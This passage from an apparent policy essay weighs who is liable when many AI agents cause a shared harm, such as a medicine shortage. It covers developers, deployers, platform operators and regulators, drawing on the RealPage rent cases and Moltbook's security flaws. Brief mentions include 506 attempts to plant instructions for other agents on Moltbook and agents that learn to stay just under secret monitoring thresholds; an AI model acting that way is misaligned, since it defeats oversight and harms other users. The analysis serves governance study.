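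Two proposals in Congress would make developers liable more often. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make them liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, but it would not address a medicine shortage. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers liable even if they took reasonable care. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes this choice between strict liability and negligence as a core dispute. Trahan's approach suits collective harm better, because the hospitals' agents and their developers may all have been careful. But a victim would presumably still have to connect the harm to a particular developer's model.

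### Objections to making developers responsible

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that AI systems produce results their developers cannot fully anticipate. This is a good reason not to blame a developer for one specific shortage, but a weaker reason not to require it to test for crowding. A developer doesn't have to know about antibiotics to run 50 copies of its model in a simulated market and see whether they all do the same thing. Ballestero and colleagues needed only 28,800 short answers to compare 16 models. Hilbert's proposal to grade responsibility by how foreseeable the harm was would fit such a testing requirement well, since a developer has less excuse for a problem that a routine test would have found.

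Liability could also discourage companies from releasing models that anyone can download. A developer that gives its model away can't recover the cost of claims through sales, and it can't update copies on other people's computers. If such companies stopped releasing models, more agents would run on the few that remained, and agents that share a model are the most likely to act alike. The EU directive avoids some of this by exempting free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

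*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* suggests holding whoever runs the model liable. That would protect open models, but a hospital running its own copy would be responsible for a pattern it couldn't see. The Harvard researchers Farrar interviewed would tolerate low-risk open models and hold their creators liable only for malice or extreme carelessness.

Making developers watch for collective harm could also give them power over their customers, because they would have commercially valuable information. A developer that added up its hospital customers' antibiotic orders would know about a shortage before the wholesaler did, and might also be selling agents to the wholesaler. A tool like Clio could remove the hospitals' names, which would give them some privacy, but the developer would still have the total, which is the commercially valuable part. Testing a model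 in simulated markets before its release requires no customer data, so a developer can take on that duty without gaining this power.

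## Can the organisations that deploy agents own it?

A hospital decides what its purchasing agent may buy, how much it may spend and when a person has to approve an order, so the hospital is the obvious party to pay when the agent does something wrong. But the hospital sees only its own orders, so it can't watch for a collective harm, and it can rarely prevent one by itself. Even so, US landlords who used the same rent-pricing software have agreed to pay renters about $360 million over a pattern that no single landlord created. Prosecutors and the renters' lawyers described the landlords' separate decisions as an agreement, which would be much harder with the ten hospitals.

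### The case for deployers

Deployers choose an agent's task and permissions, and they profit from its work. Victims can also find them. The tenth hospital may not know which models the other agents run on, but the wholesaler can tell it who bought the boxes.

Agency law supports holding the deployer responsible. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether the deployer authorised what the agent did, and not to treat the AI as a legal actor in its own right, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). Employers also generally have to pay for harm that their employees wrongfully cause at work, even if the employer was careful.

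*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Promise Theory, a way of modelling cooperation between independent actors. In this theory, whoever accepts a service is responsible for what they do with it. An agent doesn't have to act on its model's advice, and its owner doesn't have to use the agent, so the owner is ultimately responsible. But the theory also says that nobody can make promises on another's behalf, so a hospital can promise that its own agent will order sensibly but can't promise anything about the other nine agents.

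Employer liability has a similar limit, because it makes an employer pay for harm only when an employee has done something wrong. If a human buyer had ordered 150 boxes during a shortage, nobody could have sued the hospital for it, and giving the job to software doesn't change that.

Agency law can also expose vendors to liability. A US court let discrimination claims against the software company Workday go ahead on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. Vendors and deployers can divide liability by contract, but Frankfurt Kurnit points out that these contracts don't bind consumers or regulators. A hospital might get its software supplier to reimburse it, but their contract wouldn't block a claim by the tenth hospital.

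### What California's AB 316 settles

After its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the passenger 812 Canadian dollars. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from making a similar argument. The law probably changes little, because the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had won with that argument. CITED, a group that supported the bill, acknowledged that the bill would not make a victim's case easier to prove.

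Business groups feared that the bill would also keep out evidence about who caused the harm. The final text, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, still lets a defendant present evidence that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault.

Suppose the tenth hospital sues the first in California. The first hospital can defend itself without blaming its AI. AB 316 allows it to argue that 150 boxes was a reasonable order, that it couldn't have known what nine other agents would do, and that the wholesaler would have run out anyway.

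### What a hospital can do alone

Reid and colleagues advise deployers to choose controls that suit the setting, and to recognise where their own reach ends. A hospital has four main controls, and each costs it something:

- A rate limit caps how many orders or requests the agent makes in an hour. It would do nothing about the antibiotic shortage, because each agent placed only one order. It helps when agents flood a system with requests, but an agent that checks a queue less often may lose its place to agents that check constantly.
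- A spending cap could block the extra fifty boxes. If a box costs $20, a cap of $2,000 limits the agent to 100 boxes. But if the price rises to $25, the agent can buy only 80, and the hospital's patients need 100.
- Ordering in stages cost each hospital $4,000 in the earlier example with an uncertain stock.
- Rules on counterparties limit whom the agent can deal with. A list of approved sellers protects against fraud, but all ten hospitals would approve the same honest wholesaler. Sending part of each order to a second wholesaler would reduce the pressure on the first, at whatever extra price the second one charges.

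Suppose only the first hospital orders in stages. It takes 100 boxes and the next eight hospitals take 150 each, which uses up the wholesaler's 1,300 boxes. The tenth hospital still gets nothing. The 50 boxes that the first hospital left go to the ninth, so none remain when the first hospital orders the rest.

These controls are much more effective if everyone adopts them. Budget limits substantially reduced total costs in the Beer Game, but all four agents in the chain had them, so a hospital can't infer from this result what to expect if it acts alone. Brokers' checks on stock orders are similarly limited because they catch only individual faults.

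Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, also focuses on deployers. Srinivasan describes it as the first government framework specifically for agents. It is voluntary and concentrates on precautions, whereas AB 316 removes an excuse after harm has occurred. Under it, organisations should limit what their agents can do before deploying them and make particular people accountable for them, and the organisations remain responsible for their agents' actions. This is good advice for an agent that might exceed its budget, but a hospital could follow all of it and still order 150 boxes, because its staff would see nothing wrong with the order.

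### Landlords who used the same software

Rent pricing is the closest real case. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, each of whom signs a separate contract. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software used landlords' private data, such as signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, to recommend rents to their competitors, and its "guardrails" tended to push rents above the competitive level. WSOC-TV reports that North Carolina's attorney general alleged landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments around Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham.

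Rico (2025) notes that landlords did not have to follow the recommendations. Each could say it had bought a useful tool and often taken its advice.

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. The Justice Department alleged that landlords agreed to share private data through RealPage, and that each landlord agreed with RealPage to align its prices with competitors' by using the software as designed. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) in its case against the landlord Willow Bridge adds that landlords understood that using the software this way would likely align their prices. The allegation about agreements with RealPage could succeed even if landlords never discussed rents with each other, although the department alleged that some did so at RealPage's meetings.

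The settlement with RealPage restricts both the data and the software:

- With narrow exceptions, RealPage can't use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent.
- It can train its models only on private data that is at least a year old and doesn't come from a current lease.
- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation and must set their own limits on price changes. The limits must be the same for increases and decreases.
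- A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can extend this by up to 18 months.

Another term, especially relevant to AI agents, covers buildings with too little rental history. RealPage can estimate how demand for these buildings responds to price without using private data, but competing landlords may no longer use the same estimate, because that could align their prices. The restriction therefore applies even when landlords exchange no secrets. A similar rule for the hospitals might stop all ten agents from relying on one demand forecast.

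The terms for Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments, cover the customer's side of the contract. The company can't use software that draws on competitors' private data. For most outside products, it must either get the vendor to certify that the software complies or accept a monitor. Certification is practical for a deployer that can't inspect its vendor's models, and a hospital could similarly ask its supplier to certify that it has tested many copies of the agent together. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) also forbids Willow Bridge from agreeing with other landlords, even tacitly, to use a particular product, but two landlords that independently choose the same product would not break that term.

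### Who has paid so far

RealPage paid no damages in the federal settlement and admitted no wrongdoing. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage then argued that it left the states with nothing to sue over, but the states dispute this (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

Renters sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). On 15 October 2026, a court approved settlements in which 41 defendants will pay $359,925,000. The case continues against others, according to *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action* by Robins Kaplan, one of the renters' law firms. The official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*,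 lists only landlords and property managers among the settling defendants, who deny wrongdoing. The money in these settlements therefore comes from companies that deployed RealPage's software, not from RealPage itself.

The payments are small compared with the possible gains. Greystar's share was $50 million, Multifamily Dive reports, and it manages over 820,000 apartments, according to Courthouse News, so its share comes to about $61 per apartment. If the software had raised each rent by one dollar a month, renters would have overpaid $84 per apartment over the seven years the settlements cover. The comparison is rough, because Greystar may not have used the software everywhere and much of the rent goes to other owners.

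Greystar also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, and a judge approved a similar deal with the landlord LivCor in June, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that five other attorneys general can seek fines from RealPage and landlords but not damages for their residents, because the renters' settlements already cover those claims.

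### When using the same tool is not enough

Two cases about casino hotels tested how far competition law reaches when competitors use the same pricing software. In the Las Vegas case, guests sued hotels that had each licensed pricing software from Cendyn. A district court dismissed the case because separate licences with one vendor did not show that the hotels had agreed with each other, as A&O Shearman explains. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2025, holding that the hotels' independent use of the same software did not restrain competition, PYMNTS reports. In April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review that decision, according to Law360's *Richard Gibson, et al., Petitioners v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*.

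In July 2026, a different appeals court revived a similar case about Atlantic City hotels. It was the first federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). Lawyers picture a conspiracy run through a shared vendor as a wheel, with the vendor at the hub, its contracts as the spokes, and the competitors' agreement with each other as the rim. The lower court had dismissed the case because it "lacks a rim". Mayer Brown (2026) suggests that the two appeals rulings may not conflict, because only the Atlantic City guests alleged that the software pooled competitors' private data. If the ten hospitals' agents all ran on one model, there would be a hub and spokes, but no pooled data and no apparent rim.

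California's AB 325, also in force since January 2026, covers companies that use or distribute a shared pricing algorithm, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*. A California Legislature analysis defines such an algorithm as any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. This probably includes a language-model agent that several petrol stations use to react to each other's public prices. But the California Business and Professions Code's *California § 16729* (2025) makes using or distributing the algorithm illegal only as part of a conspiracy or similar agreement. Pillsbury notes that the law separately bans coercing another firm to adopt the recommended price and makes it easier for a plaintiff to start a case.

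Morgan Lewis (2025) reports that an early version of the law would have banned pricing algorithms that use competitors' private data, but that legislators dropped the ban. According to an article on Mondaq, the remaining law probably prohibits little that wasn't already illegal. It probably wouldn't cover pricing agents that keep prices high without an agreement, as in the laboratory experiments.

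New York went further for housing in October 2025, when its governor signed a law that treats landlords as having made an illegal agreement if they knowingly or recklessly set rents using software that coordinates several landlords' data. RealPage soon sued to block the law. Neither approach fits the antibiotic shortage, because the hospitals made no agreement and their agents could have reacted the same way without sharing any software.

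Competition law could even discourage the hospitals from solving the problem together. They could prevent the shortage by pooling their private order data and agreeing on a limit to how much they buy, but competition law applies to such exchanges and agreements between buyers as well as sellers. A court might well accept a limit meant to share out a scarce medicine, but the hospitals' lawyers would probably want a regulator's approval first.

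### Chains of agents from several companies

Responsibility becomes harder to trace when one company's agent passes work to another's. Suppose the first hospital's purchasing agent, from company X, asks company Y's forecasting agent how many boxes to buy, then passes the answer to company Z's ordering agent. Y's agent mistakenly recommends 500 boxes, and Z's agent orders them. Nobody at the hospital chose Y or Z, because X's agent picked them during the task.

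Srinivasan argues that existing law handles such chains badly. Employer liability depends on finding someone who authorised the agent's actions, and no human authorised this combination. Product liability law assumes that a manufacturer chooses the parts before selling the product. She also objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which of the companies loses the defence that the AI acted autonomously. The statute seems to deny all of them that defence, since each developed or used AI that allegedly caused the harm, but it doesn't settle how they should divide the loss.

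She proposes three changes to the law:

- Companies would have to keep a log of every handoff between agents, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it.
- A common identity standard would connect each agent to its developer.
- Legislators would decide how to divide liability. They could use joint and several liability, divide the loss according to fault, or presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent, which delegates the work, bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise.

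Under that presumption, company X would start out responsible for the order for 500 boxes. X could use the log to show that Y's forecast was wrong. This would give X a reason to keep good records and to make its agent choose reliable partners. But X is a software developer, so the rule could shift some of the burden away from the hospital that deployed the agent.

Much of the technology for these records exists. The OpenTelemetry project has published a standard way to record agents' actions, and the US standards body NIST has made agent identity a research priority. Srinivasan argues that a law requiring companies to use such tools is missing.

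Her proposals help much less when agents never communicate. In the original shortage, no hospital's agent passed anything to another hospital's agent. Perfect handoff logs would show ten separate purchases from the same wholesaler, and the presumption would have no orchestrating agent to apply to. The warning that prompted the orders might not appear in the logs, because reading a public notice isn't a handoff between agents.

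The logs would help if the ten purchases had a common source. Suppose each of the ten purchasing agents had consulted Y's forecasting agent and received the same advice, to order 150 boxes. Anyone who compared the logs would see that all ten orders followed advice from Y, and Y's position would look more like RealPage's. But each hospital holds only its own log, which contains one reasonable forecast, so somebody else would have to collect all ten.

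## Can the operators of platforms where agents meet own it?

The ordering platform receives all ten orders, so its operator can add them up and hold some back before the boxes leave the warehouse. The operator is therefore better placed than a hospital or a model developer to watch for the shortage and prevent it. But strict controls may drive customers away, and the law rarely makes the operator pay for a harm that no user is to blame for. Agents can also deal with each other in places with no operator.

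### The platforms in 2026

Operators of online marketplaces have the most control, because offers and orders pass through their systems. Reid and colleagues describe how pricing software from firms such as Revionics changes retailers' prices many times a day in response to competitors' prices on Amazon. In freight, HappyRobot's agents negotiate rates with carriers for companies including DHL, though people still negotiate for most carriers.

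Card networks have started to let agents make payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, shows the merchant and both banks that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar services around the same time. A card network has records of payments to many competing sellers, which no single marketplace has. But the record of a $3,000 payment to a wholesaler doesn't normally show that a hospital bought 150 boxes of antibiotics.

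Tool registries are directories where agents find software to use, such as a price comparison service. Other agents increasingly write these tools. Reid and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute research on tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. The share of these tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

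There are also social networks for agents. The best known is Moltbook, where agents post, comment and vote.

In principle, the operators could do the following:

| Platform | See | Slow down | Refuse | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | Every offer and order made on it | Delay or limit orders | Reject orders, suspend accounts | Cancel orders before delivery |
| Card network | Payments to many sellers, but rarely the goods | Limit payments or ask the cardholder to confirm | Decline payments | Return the money, but not the goods |
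| Tool registry | Who publishes each tool, but often not who uses it | Delay new tools and updates | Remove a tool | Nothing that agents have already done with it |
| Social network | Posts, votes and private messages | Limit how often agents post | Delete posts and accounts | Nothing that agents did after reading a post |

### How the design of a marketplace changes the result

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, where agents buy restaurant meals or contractors' services. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer's agent searches for businesses, messages them, receives offers and pays for one. The agent's score is the value of the purchase to the customer minus the price, and a purchase has no value unless it includes everything the customer asked for. The researchers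 ran each experiment five times.

When the platform showed each agent the three best matches, customers' total benefit came close to the best possible with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When an ordinary search returned 100 businesses instead of three, that benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents also accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time and rarely took the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, although it was 4.5 times in the mildest case. An agent breaks no marketplace rule by taking the first acceptable offer. But if most agents do this, businesses gain more from replying quickly than from cutting prices, and customers get worse deals.

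An operator could probably reduce this problem by collecting offers for a minute and releasing them together. In a separate test, the strongest models chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, regardless of its position in the search results. They may therefore also compare offers fairly if they see them all at once, but Bansal and colleagues didn't test this remedy.

The experiments used 2025 models that did not learn from earlier purchases, so the percentages may be out of date. The finding that small changes to a market's rules can change who does well is more likely to hold, and the operator writes those rules.

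### What an operator could do

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a long list of controls for markets of agents. They mainly worry that many limited agents could together match human abilities across all tasks without anyone noticing, but several of their controls would also apply to a medicine shortage.

One option is for the platform's operator to link every agent to a verified person or firm. Each agent would have a cryptographic key that nobody else can forge, and the operator would list the key in a central directory next to the owner's name. Any agents created by that agent would have the same owner. The operator could then set limits for each hospital instead of each account, so a hospital couldn't get around a limit by letting its agent make copies.

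Mastercard's system identifies purchases by agents, and Google's payment protocol uses digitally signed "mandates", but there is no general identity system for agents yet. One reason, Reid and colleagues point out, is that a company has no incentive to issue identities to agents it doesn't control.

A shared message format makes orders easy to add up. If every order has separate fields for the product, quantity and price, software can calculate the total without interpreting any text. Offers in the Microsoft experiment had this structure, which is common in online shopping. But if one hospital's agent enters "10" to mean ten boxes and another's means ten cases, the total will be wrong. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms also define the key terms.

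Tomašev and colleagues also propose limits that tighten as activity rises. The operator might start by charging more per transaction or slowing down particular agents, then pause everything inessential if that didn't work. Stock exchanges already have similar halts, but tiered limits for markets of AI agents are still a proposal.

In a simple version, the ordering platform could fill each hospital's order in full until orders reach 60% of the stock, or 780 boxes. After that, it would send each hospital 100 boxes and hold back the rest of its order. The first six hospitals would get 150 boxes each and the last four would get 100, which uses all 1,300 boxes in stock. If the limit started at 70% instead, a seventh hospital would get 150 boxes and the tenth would get only 50.

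This rule favours hospitals that order early, so agents that knew about it might rush to order. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the thresholds secret, because agents could otherwise learn to stay just below them. But a hospital can't plan around a secret rule or easily challenge it.

For shared resources, they suggest fees based on the damage an agent does to other users. For example, an agent that adds text to a shared database might pay a high fee if 95% of the text is already there, because duplicates make everyone's searches slower and less accurate. They also suggest that agents pay a deposit before high-stakes tasks and lose it if they behave maliciously or negligently. Deposits would not help with the antibiotic shortage, because all ten hospitals would get theirs back.

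The most ambitious proposal is to analyse which agents influence which. The operator would draw a map in which each agent is a point and a line joins any two that exchange messages, money or tasks. Software would search the map for suspicious patterns, such as money moving in a circle or a cluster of supposedly independent sellers fixing prices. If the map also recorded dates, it could show a behaviour spreading, as cheating did in Vaid's networks.

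But on such a map the antibiotic shortage would look like a normal week, with ten hospitals connected to one wholesaler and not to each other. The map would also have to show what each agent had read to reveal the warning as the common source. Tomašev and colleagues note that existing methods come from the study of human social networks and may need changes, because agents can copy themselves or disappear.

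### Moltbook's missing identity checks

In January 2026, Moltbook became famous as a network where 1.5 million AI agents talked to each other. *Hacking Moltbook*, published by the security company Wiz, reports that Wiz researchers found a key in the site's public code within minutes of visiting. The key let anyone read and change the whole database. The database listed only about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook fixed the problem within about three hours of Wiz's first message.

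The 1.5 million figure counts registrations, not working agents. Moltbook did not limit registrations, so anyone could create millions of agents with a short program. It also didn't check whether an "agent" was an AI, so people could post as agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found about 185,000 active agents in a dataset of more than 4 million posts. The 17,000 figure counts owner records, and one person could have more than one.

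If the ordering platform had the same weakness and each hospital had 88 agents, the platform would have 880 accounts. A limit of 100 boxes per account would then allow orders for 88,000 boxes. Reputation scores would fail too, because a hospital's agents could all praise each other. Reid and colleagues report that no reputation system in use both resists fake identities and encourages honest criticism.

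Checking owners when they register isn't enough, either. The exposed database included the tokens that agents used to prove their identity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* explains that an attacker with an agent's valid token could act as that agent. Even a perfect record of who owned each agent would then lead an investigator to the wrong person.

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In MediaPost's *Meta Moltbook Acquisition Teases Fully Automated Future*, a Meta executive describes the site as a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". Digital Today reports that a few days after the purchase, Moltbook changed its terms to make users fully responsible for what their agents do. That may be fair when one agent posts something defamatory, but when many agents cause harm together, it leaves thousands of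 owners responsible for a pattern that only Moltbook can see.

### Do the laws for content platforms apply?

Courts have apparently not yet decided how these laws apply to platforms for agents, but the laws' wording gives some guidance. Section 230 protects a service from liability only for information that another person or entity provided. An agent is not a person or company, but its deployer is, so Moltbook could probably claim this protection for posts by its users' agents. It would have a weaker case for posts by an agent that Meta ran itself.

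Section 230 is less useful to the ordering platform. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), a federal appeals court let a city forbid rental websites to process bookings for unlicensed homes, because the rule concerned transactions and not what the sites published. A rule that made the ordering platform hold back large orders would also concern transactions. Without such a rule, the operator may not need immunity, because the tenth hospital would still have to find a law that makes the operator pay.

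In the EU, the Digital Services Act's duty to assess systemic risks would be more useful than its safe harbour, but Moltbook is probably far too small for the duty to apply. Even if all 1.5 million registered agents counted as European users, they would be only about 3% of the 45 million that trigger it. The Act defines users as people and organisations, so the number of users is probably closer to 17,000. Both laws mostly exclude payments through a card network, because the network isn't publishing or storing anyone's posts.

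### Is leaving agents alone a design choice?

A victim could instead sue the operator over how it designed the platform. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a method for tracing an AI system's actions back to the human choices behind them. They worry about cases where a user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and the AI creates other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user never asked them to copy anything.

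Under their method, a court would look at how the system pursues goals, as a substitute for intent, and how it predicts results, as a substitute for foresight. It would treat the system's safety architecture as evidence of whether people took enough care. The court would then map how the people, companies and AI systems affected each other, and divide the blame among developers, deployers and users.

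The same reasoning can extend to platform operators. Letting agents interact without limits or monitoring is a decision about safety architecture, so a court could ask whether a careful operator would have made it. Moltbook's lack of a registration limit would count against its operator. A study cited by Reid and colleagues would too, because it found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents on Moltbook. Sixty of these were duplicate posts from one source, which a simple filter could have caught.

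The strongest objection to holding operators responsible is that nobody yet knows what a careful operator would do. Wiz makes a similar argument about the weaknesses it found, saying that the platforms probably lack limits because they are so new. Controls can also backfire, as the added warning did in the commuting experiment. The US Supreme Court held in the Twitter case that offering everyone the same service does not make a company responsible for what some users do with it.

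These are good reasons not to make operators read every message or foresee every pattern. They are much weaker reasons to excuse an operator that doesn't limit registrations or add up orders, since both measures take little effort and are well understood. Even so, a duty of care wouldn't always help the victim. An operator that set its limit at 70% of the stock might have been careful and still left the tenth hospital 50 boxes short.

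### What the operator gains and loses

Suppose a box costs $20 and the platform earns 2%, or 40 cents. In the week of the shortage it sells 1,300 boxes instead of 1,000 and earns an extra $120. Losing one hospital as a customer would cost it about $2,080 a year in commission on this antibiotic alone. So the operator may worry less about the extra commission than about annoying its customers.

An operator that limits orders has reason to worry about rivals that don't. Suppose ten hospitals buy from a wholesaler that has 1,300 boxes. A strict platform allows each hospital 100 boxes, while a rival selling the same stock sets no limit, so a hospital that moves there can order 150. If six hospitals move, orders total 1,300 and nobody goes short. If a seventh moves, orders total 1,350, and the hospital that goes short could be one that stayed on the strict platform.

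Tomašev and colleagues warn of a similar race to the bottom among agents, because safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive. They suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more. Similarly, a strict platform could charge more for guaranteeing each hospital its usual 100 boxes during a shortage, and some hospitals would pay for that. But it would have to reserve the stock in advance, because otherwise the rival's customers could empty the warehouse first.

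Some operators also run their own agents. If the ordering platform's operator ran an agent that bought and resold medicines, it would be trading with knowledge of every hospital's orders and the secret thresholds. Secret thresholds are therefore fair only if the operator stays out of the market or someone independent checks its conduct. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that powerful interests could take over a market's central controls and disable them or use them against others.

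A small operator couldn't pay for much of the harm either. At 40 cents a box and 1,000 boxes a week, the platform earns $20,800 a year from the antibiotic, so a $100,000 loss is almost five years of that income. Meta or Mastercard could easily afford such a loss, but size alone doesn't give a company better information about a shortage.

### Several platforms, or none

Now suppose five hospitals use one ordering platform and five use another, and both platforms sell from the same wholesaler. Each platform receives orders for 750 boxes, but its limits start at 780, so neither acts, although the orders total 1,500. The platforms could prevent this by sharing a running total for each product, without naming any hospital. The wholesaler could also show both platforms how much stock it has left. But someone would have to arrange this and decide which platform holds back orders first.

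A limit on one platform can also push agents to another. Reid and colleagues give the example of shopping agents that all switch to the cheapest insurer or energy supplier. The sudden demand may make that company raise its price, and the agents all switch again. Each company sees a wave of customers arrive and leave, but only someone who can watch the whole market will see the cycle.

On the open internet, there may be nobody to add up the orders. A large part of the problem is identifying agents. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a free service that helped make secure web connections nearly universal by issuing certificates automatically, but agents have no equivalent. Cancelling an agent's credential is also difficult, because there's no reliable way to tell everyone who might check it. Credentials that expire quickly avoid this problem, but they don't suit long-running agents.

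Stopping a run of orders would be harder still. A halt would have to work across many marketplaces and registries, and Reid and colleagues report that no standards body has brought the operators together to plan one. It is also unclear whether a company that triggered a halt would have legal protection against those who lost money from it.

Card networks and tool registries come closest to filling this gap, because agents that share no marketplace may still pay through the same network or get advice from the same tool. If all ten hospitals' agents relied on the same forecasting tool, the registry could suspend the tool's listing, although agents that had already connected might go on using it. A card network could slow a surge of agent payments to medicine wholesalers. But it couldn't tell from the payments how badly each hospital needed the medicine, so it might block the one that needed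 antibiotics most. It would also miss hospitals that pay by invoice.

A hospital can still partly protect itself. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to let their agents deal only through services that have the identity checks and other safeguards they rely on. During a shortage, though, a hospital that follows this advice may lose the last boxes to a less careful buyer.

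## What must be left to regulators?

A regulator's rules apply to everyone in the market, so it can make a careless buyer adopt safeguards that a hospital or platform elsewhere could not impose. Bank supervisors have long used this power against harm that no single firm causes.

### Sound banks that fail together

Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors mostly checked banks one at a time to see whether each had enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Suppose ten banks each have £100 billion of assets and £5 billion of capital, and each holds £20 billion of the same mortgage bonds. One bank could sell its bonds without moving the price much. But if all ten sell after the same bad news and the price falls by a quarter, each loses £5 billion, which is all its capital, even though a supervisor checking any one of them a week earlier would have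 found it sound.

No public body in the UK had clear responsibility for this kind of failure until a 2012 law gave the job to a new committee of the Bank of England, the Financial Policy Committee. The July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the committee's main task as identifying, monitoring and reducing systemic risks, in the financial sense. The committee's members are publicly named, and MPs can question them, as the Treasury Committee (2026) did in July. Thompson's overseers would work in much the same way, because they too would be given their duty before anything went wrong.

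The Bank checks the system partly through stress tests. It writes a scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and works out how much each large bank would lose. A bank that would end up with too little capital has to strengthen itself. These tests don't show how the banks' reactions would affect each other, so in 2023 and 2024 the Bank ran an exercise with about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms. Each firm described what it would do during a ten-day market shock. The Bank worked out how these actions would combine, then asked the firms again, and found that their combined reactions made the shock worse.

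### A buffer that banks can use in a crisis

The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that banks must hold against their UK lending. The committee can raise it when risks build up across the system and cut it when losses arrive. The rate was still 2% in November 2026, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026). At that rate, a bank with £100 billion of risk-adjusted UK loans holds an extra £2 billion. If the committee cuts the rate to zero, the bank can lose that £2 billion without breaking the rules, or use it to lend more. If the bank otherwise needs £10 of capital for every £100 of loans, the £2 billion supports £20 billion of new lending.

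In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the committee cut the buffer from 1% to zero and estimated that this would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. Business lending rose, but the government was also guaranteeing loans, so it is hard to tell how much the cut helped.

Spain provides better evidence, because it had made its banks build a similar reserve from 2000. Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017) found that during the crisis, each extra percentage point of capital in this reserve raised a bank's lending to firms by about 9 percentage points. The reserve apparently softened the crisis but was far too small to prevent it, and Spain still needed European money to rescue its banks in 2012.

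A medicines agency could copy the idea by requiring each hospital to keep 50 spare boxes of the antibiotic in normal times and letting hospitals use them once a warning appears. Hospitals would then have less reason to all order extra boxes at the same time. The agency wouldn't need to know anything about their AI agents, but the hospitals would have to pay for storage and throw away expired boxes.

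### Tools for supervising agents

Other tools would have to deal with the agents themselves. Pooled incident reports are probably the cheapest of these. Reid and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents record harms only once they become public. Companies worry about their reputations, so they rarely share the subtler failures they find internally, though these would be the most useful to others.

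The AI Act requires model developers to send some reports to the AI Office and makers of high-risk systems to send some to national authorities, as Nugteren explains, but each company can describe only what its own logs show. Even with the logs combined, finding the cause of a failure would take a lot of work. Nugteren cites a study in which advanced AI identified the agent responsible for a failure only 53.5% of the time, and the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed over 30 hours to label the failures and were unsure about 15–30% of them.

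In the antibiotic shortage, only the tenth hospital would have anything to report, so the agency would also need the power to demand the other nine hospitals' records.

Joint exercises could find the problem before a shortage. A company can test its agent against imitations of its competitors' agents, but Reid and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on its guesses about how those agents work. A regulator could instead require every supplier to enter its real agent in a simulated market, send all the agents the same warning and add up their orders. It would have to repeat the exercise because agents don't always act the same way and the market changes. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes a test against a handful of others and, six months later, competes with dozens.

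A regulator could also limit how many agents in a market run on the same model. Bank supervisors have a similar rule that generally stops a bank from lending more than a quarter of its core capital to one borrower. But the evidence that limiting agents this way would help is weak, because mixing models barely reduced crowding in the trucking simulation and sometimes made overload worse in Johnson's study.

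Requiring deployers to disclose which models they use is a better first step. How much good a developer can do by changing its model depends on its market share, which it may not know. An agency could work out that share by asking all ten hospitals which model they use.

Finally, a regulator could order a pause across several platforms. It might tell every platform to keep filling antibiotic orders, but only up to each hospital's usual 100 boxes, until someone has checked the stock.

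### What financial authorities had done by late 2026

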